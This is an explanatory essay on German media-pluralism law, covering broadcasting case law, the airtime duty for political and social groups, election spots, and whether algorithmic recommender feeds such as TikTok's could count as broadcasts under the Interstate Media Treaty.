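# Airtime duties for political groups and recommender feeds: German media-pluralism law and the limits of the broadcasting comparison

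## What is the German idea of media pluralism, and how does a feed choose what people see?

In German law, media pluralism means that the media reflect the range of opinions in society, and that no government, party or company dominates how the public forms its views. The law mostly leaves this to competition among newspapers, but it requires a private television or radio channel with a full range of content to give the country's significant political, ideological and social groups an adequate say. Section 59 of the Interstate Media Treaty (Medienstaatsvertrag) sets out this airtime duty. The sixteen German states have regulated broadcasting, online media and platforms through the treaty since November 2020.

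Many people now see political content in a feed, the list of posts or videos that a platform such as TikTok, Instagram or X orders separately for each user. This order can put one party near the top of millions of screens and leave another out of sight, although no editor schedules it like an evening of television. Whether the airtime duty could apply to this ordering depends partly on the reasons for the duty, which come from constitutional case law going back to 1961, and partly on how platforms handle a post between its upload and its appearance in a feed.

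### Why broadcasting and the press follow different rules

Article 5 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protects the press and broadcasting in the same sentence. Their separate legal treatment grew out of a dispute over a television company. In July 1960 the federal government under Chancellor Konrad Adenauer founded Deutschland-Fernsehen GmbH to run a second national channel. The states could join, but none did, and a month later the Federal Republic held all the shares. The government could also nominate up to ten members of the supervisory council, which had at most fifteen. The states of Hamburg and Hesse challenged the plan in court. *Adenauer-Fernsehen*, a history sheet from the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), dates the end of the plan to an interim order in December 1960, two months before the final ruling.

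That ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court's *First Television Case* (1961), contains most of the later doctrine in brief. The Court held that broadcasting is both a "medium" of public opinion and a "factor" in it, because a broadcaster passes opinions on and also shapes them by selecting and arranging what it airs. The judges singled out the decision about what not to broadcast. This point applies to a ranked feed more easily than anything else in the judgment.

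Newspapers also select what they publish, but Germany had a fairly large number of independent papers with competing political and religious outlooks, whereas technical limits and very high costs kept the number of broadcasters small. The Court therefore demanded laws that keep broadcasting out of the hands of the State or any single social group. All relevant groups must have influence in a broadcaster's governing bodies and a say in its overall programming, and the content must meet a minimum of balance, objectivity and mutual respect.

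The Federal Constitutional Court held in the *Third Broadcasting Case* (1981) that the legislature must regulate broadcasting to protect the range of opinion even if frequencies become plentiful and broadcasting becomes cheap. The duty therefore did not end when cable and satellite eased the scarcity of frequencies. The case concerned a Saarland law allowing private broadcasting, under which Freie Rundfunk AG, a company in formation, had been seeking a licence since 1967. The Court struck the law down because its rules were insufficient. It held that broadcasting freedom serves another freedom, the free formation of opinion by individuals and the public. Keeping the State out is necessary for this but not enough. The legislature must also create a "positive order", meaning rules on content, organisation and procedure which ensure that existing opinions find expression as widely and completely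 as possible.

The company argued that commercial stations need large audiences and so would hardly serve only one group. The Court thought that expectation too uncertain. The company added that the public broadcasters already gave every group a hearing, but the Court replied that adding one-sided private channels could still upset the balance. Free competition might not produce a "market of opinions", and mistakes in this field are hard to reverse. Private broadcasting also lacked the long history over which the press had reached a certain equilibrium.

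The judges found that nobody could count on a free market in broadcasting to succeed, and that the legislature may not take that risk with such an important medium. They did not find that the market would fail. A fair objection is that almost any new medium would fail this test. Under the same reasoning, a medium could also outgrow special rules, as the Court thought the press had.

Five years later private television had begun on a small scale. At the end of 1985 about 18 percent of West German households could connect to cable, and roughly a third of those had done so. Two hundred and one Social Democratic members of the Bundestag challenged Lower Saxony's new broadcasting act, and in the *Fourth Broadcasting Case* (1986) the Federal Constitutional Court approved what Germans call the dual system. Public broadcasters, which reach nearly everyone and rely largely on fees, supply the "basic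 provision". As long as they do so, private channels are allowed to be less balanced. The Court expected them to be less balanced because a channel that relies on advertising must attract a mass audience at low cost, so programmes for small audiences come second.

Private channels must still meet a "basic standard" of balanced plurality. Every strand of opinion, including minority opinion, must be able to find expression in private broadcasting, and no single broadcaster or programme may exert a one-sided, highly imbalanced influence on public opinion. The Court called balanced plurality a target that a legislature can only approach, because there are no clear criteria for it, and did not require arithmetical equality between opinions. This reasoning makes it difficult to express the German standard as a percentage.

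In these early judgments, the court repeatedly cited scarce frequencies and high cost. In later ones, it relied more on broadcasting's wide reach, topicality and suggestive force, which remain even when there are more channels.

### Internal and external pluralism

Lawyers distinguish internal from external pluralism by where the diversity arises. Under internal pluralism, a single channel or service must contain the range of opinion. The public broadcaster ZDF, for example, may not pursue one political line across its programmes, and representatives of social groups sit on its television council. Under external pluralism, diversity arises from many outlets together, each of which may be as one-sided as its publisher likes. The press is the standard case. A conservative daily need not give the Social Democrats any space, because their supporters can buy or found another paper. According to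 the Universität Greifswald's *Medienrecht* (2026), a set of lecture notes on media law, even a newspaper with a local monopoly may refuse a party's advertisements, as the Constitutional Court confirmed in 2015.

Private broadcasting falls in between, and the 1986 case shows why that is awkward. Lower Saxony required each private channel to be balanced in itself unless the other channels balanced it out. The Federal Constitutional Court questioned how a station could know when they did. Schleswig-Holstein had a workable rule, which presumed balance once viewers could receive at least four comparable full channels besides the public ones, unless the regulator formally found otherwise.

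The Court also objected to a provision that let Lower Saxony's regulator reprimand an individual station when the stations as a group lacked balance. Such an imbalance exists only in the stations' combined programming, so nobody can show that one particular station caused it. A regulator who found a party under-represented across several platforms would have the same difficulty identifying which platform was responsible.

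### Who makes the rules, and who enforces them

Also under the 1961 judgment, the federation may regulate transmission technology, while the states are responsible for the organisation of broadcasting and its programmes. The central statute is therefore a treaty among the sixteen states rather than a federal act. The state media authorities (Landesmedienanstalten) license private channels, check that they follow the law and their licences, and enforce both.

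Neither rule-making nor enforcement may become a tool of the government of the day. An airtime duty carries this risk because whoever enforces it must judge whether the government's rivals have had a fair hearing. In 1981 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected Saarland's law partly because it left licences to the discretion of the state government. In 1986 the Court struck down a clause that let Lower Saxony's licensing authority, a government body, allocate broadcasting times. It accepted the separate supervisory body created by the same act, which was legally independent and took no instructions. That body's assembly had at least 26 members, of whom the state parliament appointed only five. The principle also applies to funding. Under the Court's *Cable penny* decision (1994), the procedure for setting the broadcasting fee must shield public broadcasters from outside influence.

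Political parties gained influence in the public broadcasters' councils despite the broadcasters' formal independence. Most council members came from churches, unions and other groups, but Hans Wolfgang Rombach's 1986 essay *Die gegenwärtige Entwicklung des Rundfunks in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* described how they had formed factions called "circles of friends", through which the parties took the lead. Even church representatives ended up on a party's ticket. Rombach was not a neutral observer, but he knew the councils well, having run the department responsible for broadcasting law in North Rhine-Westphalia's state chancellery until 1984. In 2014 the Constitutional Court limited members close to the State, including party politicians, to a third of the seats in ZDF's councils.

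### From posts to a feed

According to the Universität Greifswald notes, a social network reduces the variety that each user actually sees, although it looks at first like perfect external pluralism because anyone can publish at almost no cost. The provider earns money from advertising, so it picks for each user whatever is likely to bring in the most.

The software that chooses what people see in a feed is called a recommender system. In *Empfehlungsalgorithmen und Öffentlich-rechtliche Medien*, a white paper for Luxembourg's public media, Börnchen, Mein and Pause (2025) list the data it can use: search history, time spent on particular content, likes, group memberships, a user's own posts, how quickly someone comes back, age, gender and place of residence. They regard personalisation as the real novelty, because older media showed everybody the same thing, while Facebook or TikTok looks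 different to each person. The details vary by platform, but building a large feed typically takes four steps.

1. The system gathers candidates. Out of millions of recent posts it pulls perhaps a thousand or so, some from accounts the user follows and others that resemble what the user, or people with similar habits, responded to before.
2. For each candidate, it predicts how this particular user will react: the probability of a like, a reply, a share, a long look, or a complaint.
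3. It combines the predictions into one score, usually a weighted sum: score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where each p is the probability of a reaction and each w is the value the platform attaches to it.
4. It sorts the posts by score, then reorders and filters. It removes posts that the user has already seen or that break the platform's rules, and it may push down the fifth post in a row from the same account.

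Most of the political effect comes from the third step, although it contains nothing political. Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post A has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Post B has a 4 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.3 = 0.34 and ranks higher, though the user is less likely to like it. These weights are invented, but the mechanism is general. If one party's posts provoke more replies than another's, its share of the feed will tend to grow even if nobody at the platform intended it.

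Feeds have used machine learning for years, so "AI-driven" here refers only to feeds in which a large neural network does work that engineers used to split among many smaller models and hand-written rules. X published code for such a system in January 2026. Its "For You" feed uses a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, with a design based on xAI's language model Grok. The network takes in a user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates the probability of more than a dozen reactions to each candidate post. A weighted sum of these estimates gives the post's score, with blocking, muting and reporting counting against it. The feed still follows the four steps, but the engineers reported that they had removed every hand-made feature from the system.

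In that version, the ranking network used records of engagement, not the wording of posts. A language model that reads the posts can work out that a new video is about rent control and attacks the government before anyone has tagged it or reacted to it. Political content can then affect the ranking even if nobody wrote a rule about politics, so an inspector who searches the code for such a rule will find nothing. Börnchen and colleagues conclude that nobody can sensibly demand transparency from deep networks while accepting that they are black boxes. That may be too pessimistic, because an outsider can still measure a system's output without seeing how it works inside.

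### Algorithms in the 2018 licence-fee judgment

The Federal Constitutional Court (2018) discussed such systems in a case brought by fee payers against the contribution of 17.50 euros a month with which German households finance public broadcasting. The court upheld most of the scheme and objected only to charging people again for a second home. A fee, unlike a tax, requires a particular benefit in return, so the judges had to explain what public broadcasting still offers when so much other content is available.

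Their answer updated the argument of 1981. More providers do not by themselves produce diversity. Networks and platforms, including social media, encourage concentration among those who make, distribute and pass on content. Providers can tailor content to users' interests, "also by means of algorithms", which reinforces like-minded opinions. Their business model tries to keep people on the site for as long as possible to raise its value to advertisers, rather than to provide diversity. This is the 1986 worry about advertising, applied to time spent on the site instead of viewing figures.

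This passage is weaker on facts than on law. The judges treated the reinforcement of like-minded opinion as a danger but cited no measurements of it. Börnchen and colleagues report that some popular beliefs about echo chambers have failed empirical tests, and the Greifswald notes also advise against overrating the effect in practice. Under the Court's own reasoning, this may matter less than it seems, because in 1981 the Court already considered uncertainty about the market enough to require safeguards.

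The Court concluded from this that public broadcasters have a greater responsibility and must supply well-researched information as a counterweight. It placed no duty on the platforms. The states had not extended their older rules to platforms by the end of 2025 either. According to the Global Media Registry's *Media Ownership Monitor Deutschland* (2025), a legal survey of media ownership, the rules against dominant power over opinion still start from a company's share of the television audience, and online intermediaries face no comparable control.

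## What must a German broadcaster do for political and social groups?

A private full-range channel in Germany must give the country's significant groups an adequate say, but outside election campaigns no party or union can claim a fixed number of minutes from it. The duty comes from half a sentence in *§ 59 Meinungsvielfalt, regionale Fenster*, the treaty's section on diversity of opinion. That half-sentence doesn't list the groups or set a percentage. Exact figures appear only in neighbouring rules on election spots and audience shares.

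### The wording of section 59

Section 59(1) first requires private broadcasting as a whole to express the diversity of opinions "im Wesentlichen" (essentially), so a gap at the edge of the spectrum does not breach the rule. Universität Greifswald's *Programmfreiheit und Programmvielfalt* (2026), a chapter of the university's media-law notes, applies this rule to all private channels together, not to each company. A conservative channel and a left-wing one can therefore satisfy it jointly. The rule matters in practice when there are too few frequencies or cable slots for all applicants, because the regulator must then weigh what each applicant would add to the overall range.

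The airtime duty protects "significant political, ideological and social forces and groups". "Political" most obviously covers parties, "ideological" (weltanschaulich) covers churches and humanist associations, and "social" covers unions, employers, farmers, environmental organisations and many others. Because the duty covers forces as well as groups, a protest movement with no membership list may count too. There is no test of significance, so an editor or a regulator has to decide whether a party with three percent support counts as significant.

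These groups must "zu Wort kommen", literally come to speak. On a strict reading, an interview with a union's leader meets this duty, but a newsreader's report about the union does not. The distinction matters when counting airtime, because a party can get a lot of coverage and hardly speak in it. Their opportunity to speak must also be "angemessen", adequate or appropriate. The word suggests proportion rather than equality, which fits the Constitutional Court's refusal to demand arithmetical equality, but it leaves open whether the proportion depends on votes, members or relevance to the topic of the day.

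The duty applies "in den Vollprogrammen", in the full-range channels. *Medienstaatsvertrag* (2020), the full treaty text, defines these as channels with varied content in which information, education, advice and entertainment form an essential part. The plural could mean that every full-range channel must give all significant groups a say, or that the channels must do so between them. The Greifswald notes do not discuss the phrase, but they fit the looser reading, because they state that a single private broadcaster has in principle no diversity obligations except the ban on highly unbalanced influence. The wording slightly favours the stricter reading, because the opening sentence on private broadcasting as a whole already covers most of what the looser one would require. Under the stricter reading, a private channel such as RTL is responsible for giving these groups a say in its own schedule,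 whereas under the looser one no particular channel is at fault if a group never gets a hearing.

The duty to minorities is weaker. Channels must "consider" their views, which they can do by reporting a view without inviting anyone who holds it.

Specialist channels, whose content is essentially of one kind, are exempt from the airtime duty. This makes sense for a music or sports channel, but Germany's private news channels, n-tv and WELT, also count as specialist channels, even though they are among the private channels that broadcast the most politics.

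They are still subject to section 59(2), under which no single channel may influence public opinion in a highly unbalanced way. This ban covers every private channel, but it is hard to breach. Unlike the airtime duty, it concerns a channel's influence on public opinion rather than what the channel airs. A regulator would have to show that the channel has such influence and that the influence is highly unbalanced, so a fiercely partisan channel with a tiny audience would probably not breach the ban.

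### What public broadcasters owe

Public broadcasters have a stricter mandate. Section 26 of the treaty commits them to objectivity and impartiality in reporting, diversity of opinion and balance, without the qualifier "essentially". Under internal pluralism, each public broadcaster must provide balance within its own programming, so ZDF cannot defend a one-sided schedule by pointing to a rival that leans the other way.

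The mandate nevertheless applies to a broadcaster's output as a whole, according to the Universität Greifswald notes. One channel may concentrate on certain subjects or a certain audience, and one talk show may have a lopsided panel, if the rest of the output makes up for it. The broadcaster decides, by its professional standards, what the mandate requires editorially. Its council supervises the result and, to satisfy the Constitutional Court, must have the power to take binding decisions rather than only advise.

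A group that feels ignored can therefore complain, but it cannot demand coverage on the evening news. The stricter mandate gives the group a stronger argument than section 59 does, but no greater personal right to airtime.

### Airtime before elections

During a Bundestag election campaign, section 68 of the treaty gives each party its own claim to adequate airtime on national private channels, provided that the authorities have admitted its list of candidates in at least one state. In European elections, the claim extends to other political associations with an admitted list. The channel may charge only its own costs. Public broadcasters air party spots for free under their own laws. The party produces the spot, and a broadcaster may refuse it only for an obvious and serious breach of criminal law. Section 68 also gives the Protestant churches, the Catholic Church and the Jewish communities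 adequate time for religious broadcasts if they ask for it.

Section 5 of the Parties Act (Parteiengesetz), which covers benefits that public bodies grant to parties, provides the measure of "adequate". The default is equal treatment, but a public body may scale the benefit to a party's importance, judged in particular by earlier election results, as long as the party gets the minimum it needs for its purpose. A party with a parliamentary group (Fraktion) in the Bundestag must receive at least half of what any other party receives. German lawyers call this graduated equality. It binds public broadcasters directly, and regulators use much the same scale to interpret "adequate" for private broadcasters.

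In an invented example, six parties are standing, four of them with parliamentary groups, and a broadcaster gives the largest party eight 90-second spots. The second party has three quarters of the largest party's votes and gets six spots. Strict proportion would give the third party 3.2 spots and the fourth 1.6, but the half rule lifts both to four. The two smallest parties get the minimum of two spots each. The largest party therefore gets four times as many spots as each of the smallest, in line with a rule of thumb from a 1974 Federal Administrative Court judgment on poster sites, which capped the ratio at about four or five to one.

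| Party | Last result | Parliamentary group | Spots | Share of all spots | Spots if votes alone counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | yes | 8 | 30.8% | 10.4 |
| B | 30% | yes | 6 | 23.1% | 7.8 |
| C | 16% | yes | 4 | 15.4% | 4.2 |
| D | 8% | yes | 4 | 15.4% | 2.1 |
| E | 4% | no | 2 | 7.7% | 1.0 |
| F | 2% | no | 2 | 7.7% | 0.5 |

The schedule comes to 26 spots, or 39 minutes. Party D has half the votes of party C but gets the same airtime. Party F's share of the airtime is nearly four times its share of the vote, while party A's is more than nine percentage points below its share of the vote. The broadcaster cannot restore A's advantage simply by giving it more spots, because if A gets ten, C and D must get five each.

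The one German rule that converts a party's importance into airtime deliberately departs from vote shares. It helps small and medium-sized parties, because airtime that mirrored the last election would help to repeat its result. The rule also works only because the claimants are a closed group, the admitted parties on a list that the electoral authorities publish. Nobody publishes such a list for significant social forces.

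### Who gets into the television debate

A seat in a televised debate can help a party more than several election spots, but no statute allocates the seats. Debates are editorial programmes, so courts weigh the broadcaster's freedom to choose its guests against the party's right to equal opportunity. They ask whether a coherent editorial concept explains the guest list, and whether the excluded party gets enough attention in the rest of the election coverage, given its importance. In 2002 the Free Democrats (FDP) went to court to get Guido Westerwelle, their candidate for chancellor, into the public broadcasters' debate between Gerhard Schröder and Edmund Stoiber. They lost because the courts accepted a debate limited to the two candidates with a realistic chance of becoming chancellor.

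The Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht (BSW), a party founded by former Left politicians in January 2024, met with both outcomes within nine months. Before the European election of June 2024, the public broadcaster WDR planned a discussion called *Wahlarena* with the Social Democrats, the Christian Democrats, the Greens, the FDP, the AfD and the Left. It left out the BSW, which had not existed at the previous European election and so had won no seats. The administrative court in Cologne accepted this, but the day before the broadcast the Higher Administrative Court in Münster reversed the decision and ordered WDR to invite the BSW's lead candidate, Fabio De Masi. The programme was meant to look ahead as well as back, and the polls put the BSW at least level with the FDP and the Left, so the programme's concept did not justify inviting those two parties and excluding the BSW.

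In February 2025 the BSW sought a place in the *Wahlarena* before the Bundestag election and lost in the same Münster court. The four guests were Olaf Scholz, Friedrich Merz, Robert Habeck and Alice Weidel, all candidates for chancellor from parties polling above ten percent. The BSW was polling at around four or five percent. The court considered the format coherent, and the Federal Constitutional Court did not intervene. The party could not rely on the half rule in the Parties Act either, because its ten members of the Bundestag had only the lesser status of a "Gruppe". A Fraktion needs five percent of the seats. The BSW missed the five-percent threshold in the election by about 9,500 votes. Nobody can say whether appearing on the programme would have made up the difference, but such a small margin helps explain why parties go to court over invitations.

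The two decisions are consistent, but they leave broadcasters with considerable power. A broadcaster that defines a programme's concept narrowly enough can usually justify a short guest list. Judges check whether the list fits the concept, but they give broadcasters much more freedom in choosing the concept. An excluded party is in an even weaker position when the debate is on a private channel such as RTL, because section 5 applies only to public bodies.

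### Audience shares and independent windows

The treaty also protects diversity by limiting ownership. Section 60 allows a company to run any number of television channels unless it acquires dominant power over opinion. According to the Global Media Registry, the law presumes such power when the company's channels together reach an average of 30 percent of the television audience over a year. A share of 25 percent is enough if the company also dominates a related market, such as advertising, radio or the press, or if its combined activities give it comparable influence.

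A company can deduct two points from its share in the 25-percent test for carrying regional windows, which are local programmes inside the national channel, and three more for giving airtime to independent third parties. A company with an actual share of 28 percent and a dominant position in advertising would come under the presumption. With both kinds of window, its share counts as 28 − 2 − 3 = 23 percent, and the presumption no longer applies.

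A company with dominant power cannot get licences for more channels. It must also sell holdings, reduce its position in related markets, or take measures to secure diversity. Those measures include a programme advisory board and third-party airtime under section 65. Even without dominant power, a company must provide this airtime on a private full-range or news channel that reaches 10 percent of the audience. A group with 20 percent must provide it on its most popular such channel, even if none of its channels reaches 10 percent. The third-party programmes must total at least 260 minutes a week, including 75 minutes between 7 pm and 11.30 pm, although regional programmes can count towards part of the total.

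These third parties are production companies, not political parties, unions or churches. The best-known example is dctp, film-maker Alexander Kluge's company, whose long interviews and news magazines ran on RTL and Sat.1 for decades. The main channel has no control over the content. The rule therefore adds an independent editor to the channel but does not require that editor to give airtime to any particular person or group.

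Section 59(4) similarly requires the two largest national full-range channels to carry regional windows, which are programmes about political, economic, social and cultural life in the individual states, at least to the extent they did in July 2002. Each window has its own licence and editorial independence, and the main broadcaster pays for it. In 2024 the states added a requirement that the two channels belong to different companies. According to the Global Media Registry, RTL and its sister channel VOX had come close to being the top two by audience share, which would have placed the duty on one group twice.

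Regulators have found it difficult to apply the limits beyond television. In January 2006 the commission that monitors media concentration (KEK) opposed the newspaper publisher Axel Springer's takeover of the television group ProSiebenSat.1. KEK started with the group's audience share of about 22 percent, added 17 percentage points for the influence of Springer's tabloid *Bild* and smaller amounts for other media, and arrived at more than 42 percent. Springer dropped the deal but continued its lawsuit. In 2014 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed that KEK had acted unlawfully, because a television share so far below the statutory thresholds could not support a finding of dominant power. KEK's method was also open to criticism because nobody can show how *Bild*'s readership should be converted into a television audience share.

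### How a breach would come to light

No German regulator publishes a running count of the minutes that private channels give to parties, unions or churches. Researchers do analyse programme content, using trained coders who sort recorded programmes by set criteria. *Programmprofile von Das Erste, ZDF, RTL, VOX, Sat.1 und ProSieben* (Maurer, 2025) reports on the longest-running such study, which has examined public and private full-range channels against the requirements of programme law since 1985. It compares the structure of the schedules, such as the balance between information and entertainment, and looks at the content of the information programmes. The study belongs to ARD, the association of regional public broadcasters, so the public side of the dual system pays for the comparison with private channels.

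Such a study can show that a channel carries little politics, but it cannot by itself prove a breach, because section 59 gives no figure to compare the result with. If a channel gave the employers' associations 40 minutes in a month and the unions 25, a regulator would still have to decide how much airtime each deserved.

The state media authorities can object to a violation, prohibit it and, as a last resort, revoke a licence. They use these powers mainly to enforce rules on advertising, the protection of minors and journalistic care, and hardly ever to enforce a channel's political balance. They hold back for legal reasons, since private channels also enjoy editorial freedom and broadcasting must stay free of state influence. As a result, there are almost no decisions on the airtime duty from which a channel could learn what "adequate" means.

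### The licence-fee judgment of October 2025

German judges have come closest to defining a failure of diversity in a case about the household fee for public broadcasting, currently 18.36 euros a month. A woman from Bavaria challenged the fee, arguing that the programmes were neither diverse nor balanced and served those in power. The Bavarian Higher Administrative Court in Munich (VGH) saw no reason to examine this claim. The court held that the opportunity to receive the programmes was enough to justify the fee, and that anyone who found them one-sided could file a programme complaint.

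On 15 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court disagreed. According to *Broadcasting fee only considered unconstitutional in case of gross failure* (Meese, 2025), the judges found nothing in the treaties that makes a household's duty to pay depend on the quality of the output, so nobody may withhold the fee over a bad programme. But the fee needs a constitutional justification, which it would lose if the public broadcasters' overall output grossly failed the requirements of diversity and balance over a long period.

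VG München (2026), the administrative court of first instance in Munich, set out the resulting test in a ruling of 14 July 2026:

1. The court looks at the entire output of all public broadcasters on radio, television and online.
2. It considers a period of at least two years, ending with the period on the disputed bill.
3. The output must show evident and regular deficits in the diversity and balance of subjects and opinions.
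4. The claimant must first make a substantiated case, and this nearly always takes an expert report of scientific quality on the overall output for those two years. Only then does the court investigate.

Courts applying the test may also compare later programmes with the output up to July 2018, which they treat as lawful because the Constitutional Court did not question it at that time. Judges therefore need not decide how much space each opinion deserves in the abstract, only whether the programmes have become much less diverse. But the Constitutional Court did not measure diversity in 2018, so a claimant has to prove a decline from a level that nobody recorded for this purpose.

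Much of what viewers complain about falls short of the threshold. The Munich court's examples were unhappiness with particular programmes, isolated breaches of the balance rules, poor public acceptance, formats or journalists with a party-political slant, and the failure to give every opinion found in "alternative media" equal weight. Weaknesses in one programme may also be offset elsewhere in the output, which includes entertainment, sport and culture as much as politics. ARD and Deutschlandradio alone run more than 60 radio channels, which would produce over a million hours of programming in two years if each broadcast around the clock. Researchers would study a sample, but even that would require the resources of an institute, which a household disputing a quarterly bill does not have.

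The claimant in the Munich case had contested 63.08 euros, including a late-payment charge, for the first three months of 2024. He objected to coverage of the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the Nord Stream pipelines, to the guests on talk shows, and to the political leanings of staff. In June 2026 the court pointed him to the new requirements. He did not reply and submitted no expert report, so the court dismissed the claim without examining the programmes. VG Bayreuth (2026), VG Ansbach (2026) and VG Regensburg (2026), three other Bavarian administrative courts, had dismissed similar claims between January and March.

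The original case went back to the VGH, where the claimant may now try to supply her proof. Only the Constitutional Court could strike the fee down, after a referral from the VGH. The presiding federal judge, Ingo Kraft, found it "extremely doubtful" on the facts so far that she would get that far, according to heise online's *Broadcasting Contribution*, a news report on the October judgment. The VGH does not seem to have decided the case by mid-July 2026, since VG München cited no such decision when it discussed the diversity test, relying instead on rulings from Baden-Württemberg, Lüneburg and Bayreuth.

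The judgment can be read as progress for people who challenge the fee, or as effectively shutting them out. The VGH had previously treated the balance of the programmes as irrelevant to the fee. Now a court must examine balance if someone brings good enough evidence, which means a systematic study of the whole output over time. The high threshold follows from the Constitutional Court's older view of balance as a target. Meese reports that the federal judges found it difficult to determine whether broadcasters achieve it. The threshold applies only to the public broadcasters and the fee. No court has worked out a comparable test for a private channel under section 59.

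### France counts the minutes

The French regulator, Arcom, applies numerical rules to political speaking time, which German authorities avoid doing. Radio and television channels record how long politicians speak and report the totals. Under rules in force since 2018, the President and the government receive a third of the speaking time outside election campaigns. The parties share the rest "equitably", according to their election results, number of elected members, standing in the polls and contribution to public debate. If a channel airs 30 hours of political speech in a quarter, the President and the government get ten, and a party entitled to 15 percent of the remainder should get three. During the official campaign for a presidential election, all candidates must receive equal speaking time.

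Arcom can enforce the count of speaking time, but channels can work around it. In December 2021 Arcom's predecessor, the CSA, formally warned the news channel CNews for placing much of the speaking time of the government and of the left-wing party La France insoumise in the middle of the night, when few people were awake to watch. Deciding whose speech to count is also difficult. The commentator Éric Zemmour appeared on CNews almost daily as a journalist, and his words did not count until September 2021, when the CSA decided that he had become a political figure.

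Reporters Without Borders challenged this weakness by asking Arcom to act against CNews for a lack of pluralism and independence. Arcom refused in April 2022, citing politicians' speaking times. On 13 February 2024 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled much of that refusal and gave Arcom six months to reconsider. It held that the regulator must consider the views of everyone who takes part in a channel's programmes, including presenters, columnists and guests. A German channel of the same type would probably count as a specialist channel, so the airtime duty would not apply and a regulator could rely only on the ban on highly unbalanced influence.

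Arcom responded in July 2024 with criteria for judging a channel as a whole: the variety of subjects, the diversity of speakers and the range of viewpoints on each subject. It looks for a "manifest and lasting" imbalance, a standard close to the one the Federal Administrative Court adopted fifteen months later. Arcom does not assign presenters and guests to political camps, which would mean keeping a register of journalists' opinions. It still counts politicians' airtime, but for everyone else it has to form an overall judgment.

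## Is a ranked feed a broadcast in law?

The airtime duty covers only full-range channels, which are by definition broadcasting, so it could apply to a feed only if the feed counted as a broadcast. Under the present treaty, it does not. Section 2 of the *Medienstaatsvertrag* defines broadcasting as a linear service of journalistic-editorial offerings in moving images or sound, which the provider intends for the general public and for simultaneous reception and distributes along a programme schedule. A service must meet all of these conditions. Most other online services count as telemedia (Telemedien), a residual class that needs no licence. Text posts and photographs contain neither moving images nor sound, so only video feeds need closer examination.

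### Three kinds of online video

In most cases, whether a service counts as a broadcast depends on whether it has a programme schedule. The treaty defines this as a lasting arrangement of programmes, in content and time, that the provider determines and the user cannot change. The terms "linear" and "simultaneous" describe the effect on the audience, which is that people who tune in at 8.15 pm all join the same programme at the same point.

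TikTok's For You page has no such schedule. The system picks the next video partly from what the user has just watched or skipped, so users keep changing the order, usually without meaning to. Two people who open the app at the same second see different videos, so reception is not simultaneous. Each video starts when the user swipes, so the service is not linear either. The page comes closer to meeting the "general public" condition, because anyone can install the app, although only one user sees each sequence. Some videos meet the journalistic-editorial condition, such as a clip from ARD's news programme *Tagesschau*, while others, such as dance videos, do not, but the software applies no journalistic standards when it orders them.

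An autoplaying stream, such as YouTube's, feels more like television because the next video starts by itself. But the viewer decides when to start, can skip ahead and has a personal queue, so the stream also fails the requirements that a broadcast be linear, simultaneous and scheduled. Streams that play continuously can still be broadcasting, even over the internet, and some streaming services run channels that may qualify because they show the same crime series to everyone around the clock. If TikTok switched off personalisation and played one fixed sequence to the whole country, the dispute would be about whether anyone had edited that sequence journalistically.

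A creator's scheduled livestream can meet all five conditions. A commentator who discusses the week's politics live on Twitch every Tuesday and Thursday at 8 pm has a fixed schedule, journalistic content and a public audience that watches simultaneously. A single spontaneous stream from a demonstration lacks the lasting schedule. Regulators and courts have required fairly little for a stream to count as broadcasting. In March 2017 the state media authorities decided that PietSmietTV, a round-the-clock Twitch channel run by a group of gamers, was unlicensed broadcasting, and the group closed it. In September 2019 the administrative court in Berlin ruled that three live video formats of the tabloid *Bild* needed a licence.

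Both decisions predate the present treaty, which has relaxed licensing. A channel needs no licence if it averages fewer than 20,000 simultaneous users over six months, or if it matters little for the formation of opinion. A channel exempt from licensing is still broadcasting, and its creator is the broadcaster, because the treaty gives that role to whoever offers the programme under their own responsibility for its content. Twitch only carries the stream, as a cable company carries RTL, so a platform can host hundreds of broadcasters without being one. The airtime duty would rarely apply even to those broadcasters, since a livestream devoted to politics or games is a specialist channel.

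### Where the treaty puts a feed instead

For services that pass on other people's content, the treaty has four main categories, with very different diversity duties.

| Category | Defining feature | Example | Diversity duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media platform | Combines channels or similar services into an overall offering that the provider determines | Cable network | Strict: fair access for channels; some networks must reserve capacity for particular channels |
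| User interface | Gives an overview from which viewers choose channels or programmes | Start screen of a smart TV | Strict: no unfair treatment in the display; certain offerings must be easy to find |
| Media intermediary | Aggregates, selects and presents third-party journalistic content, among other things, without making it an overall offering | Google Search, Facebook | Milder: transparency and a ban on discrimination |
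| Video-sharing service | Provides videos without editorial responsibility for them but organises them, for example by algorithm | YouTube | None specific to this category; its rules cover advertising and dispute settlement |

A service can belong to more than one category. The Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, the media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia, counts video-sharing platforms such as YouTube as intermediaries, alongside social networks and search engines. Falling under the last row of the table therefore does not exempt YouTube or TikTok from the intermediary rules.

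Whether a service is a media platform or an intermediary depends on whether it provides an "overall offering" (Gesamtangebot). A cable company decides which channels belong to its package, whereas Facebook lets almost anyone post and removes only what breaks its rules. The treaty lists selection and presentation among the things an intermediary does. If those activities alone created an overall offering, almost no service would be an intermediary. This weakens the argument that a finished feed is an overall offering because the user receives a single assembled list.

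The law professors Christoph Busch and Jan Oster want the law to treat intermediaries and media platforms more alike. In their *Handlungsempfehlungen zum Gutachten* (2026), a set of recommendations for the state media authorities, they note that intermediaries have milder duties although both matter greatly for public opinion. They propose stricter diversity rules for intermediaries, which would not require classifying a feed as a broadcast.

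### Editorial responsibility in EU law

The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive uses editorial responsibility to distinguish media providers from platforms. Editorial responsibility means effective control over both the selection of programmes and their organisation, in a schedule for television or in a catalogue for on-demand services. ZDF has both kinds of control because it chooses which films to show and when to show them. Netflix also has both, since it decides what enters its catalogue and how to arrange it. TikTok arranges a catalogue that its users fill.

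The EU legislature dealt with this split in 2018, when it extended the directive to video-sharing platforms. Under the definition it added, the provider has no editorial responsibility for the videos but determines their organisation, "including by automatic means or algorithms", in particular by displaying, tagging and sequencing them. The German treaty adopts nearly the same definition. A court could hardly hold that sequencing videos by algorithm is editorial responsibility, because platforms that do this would then fall outside a definition written for them.

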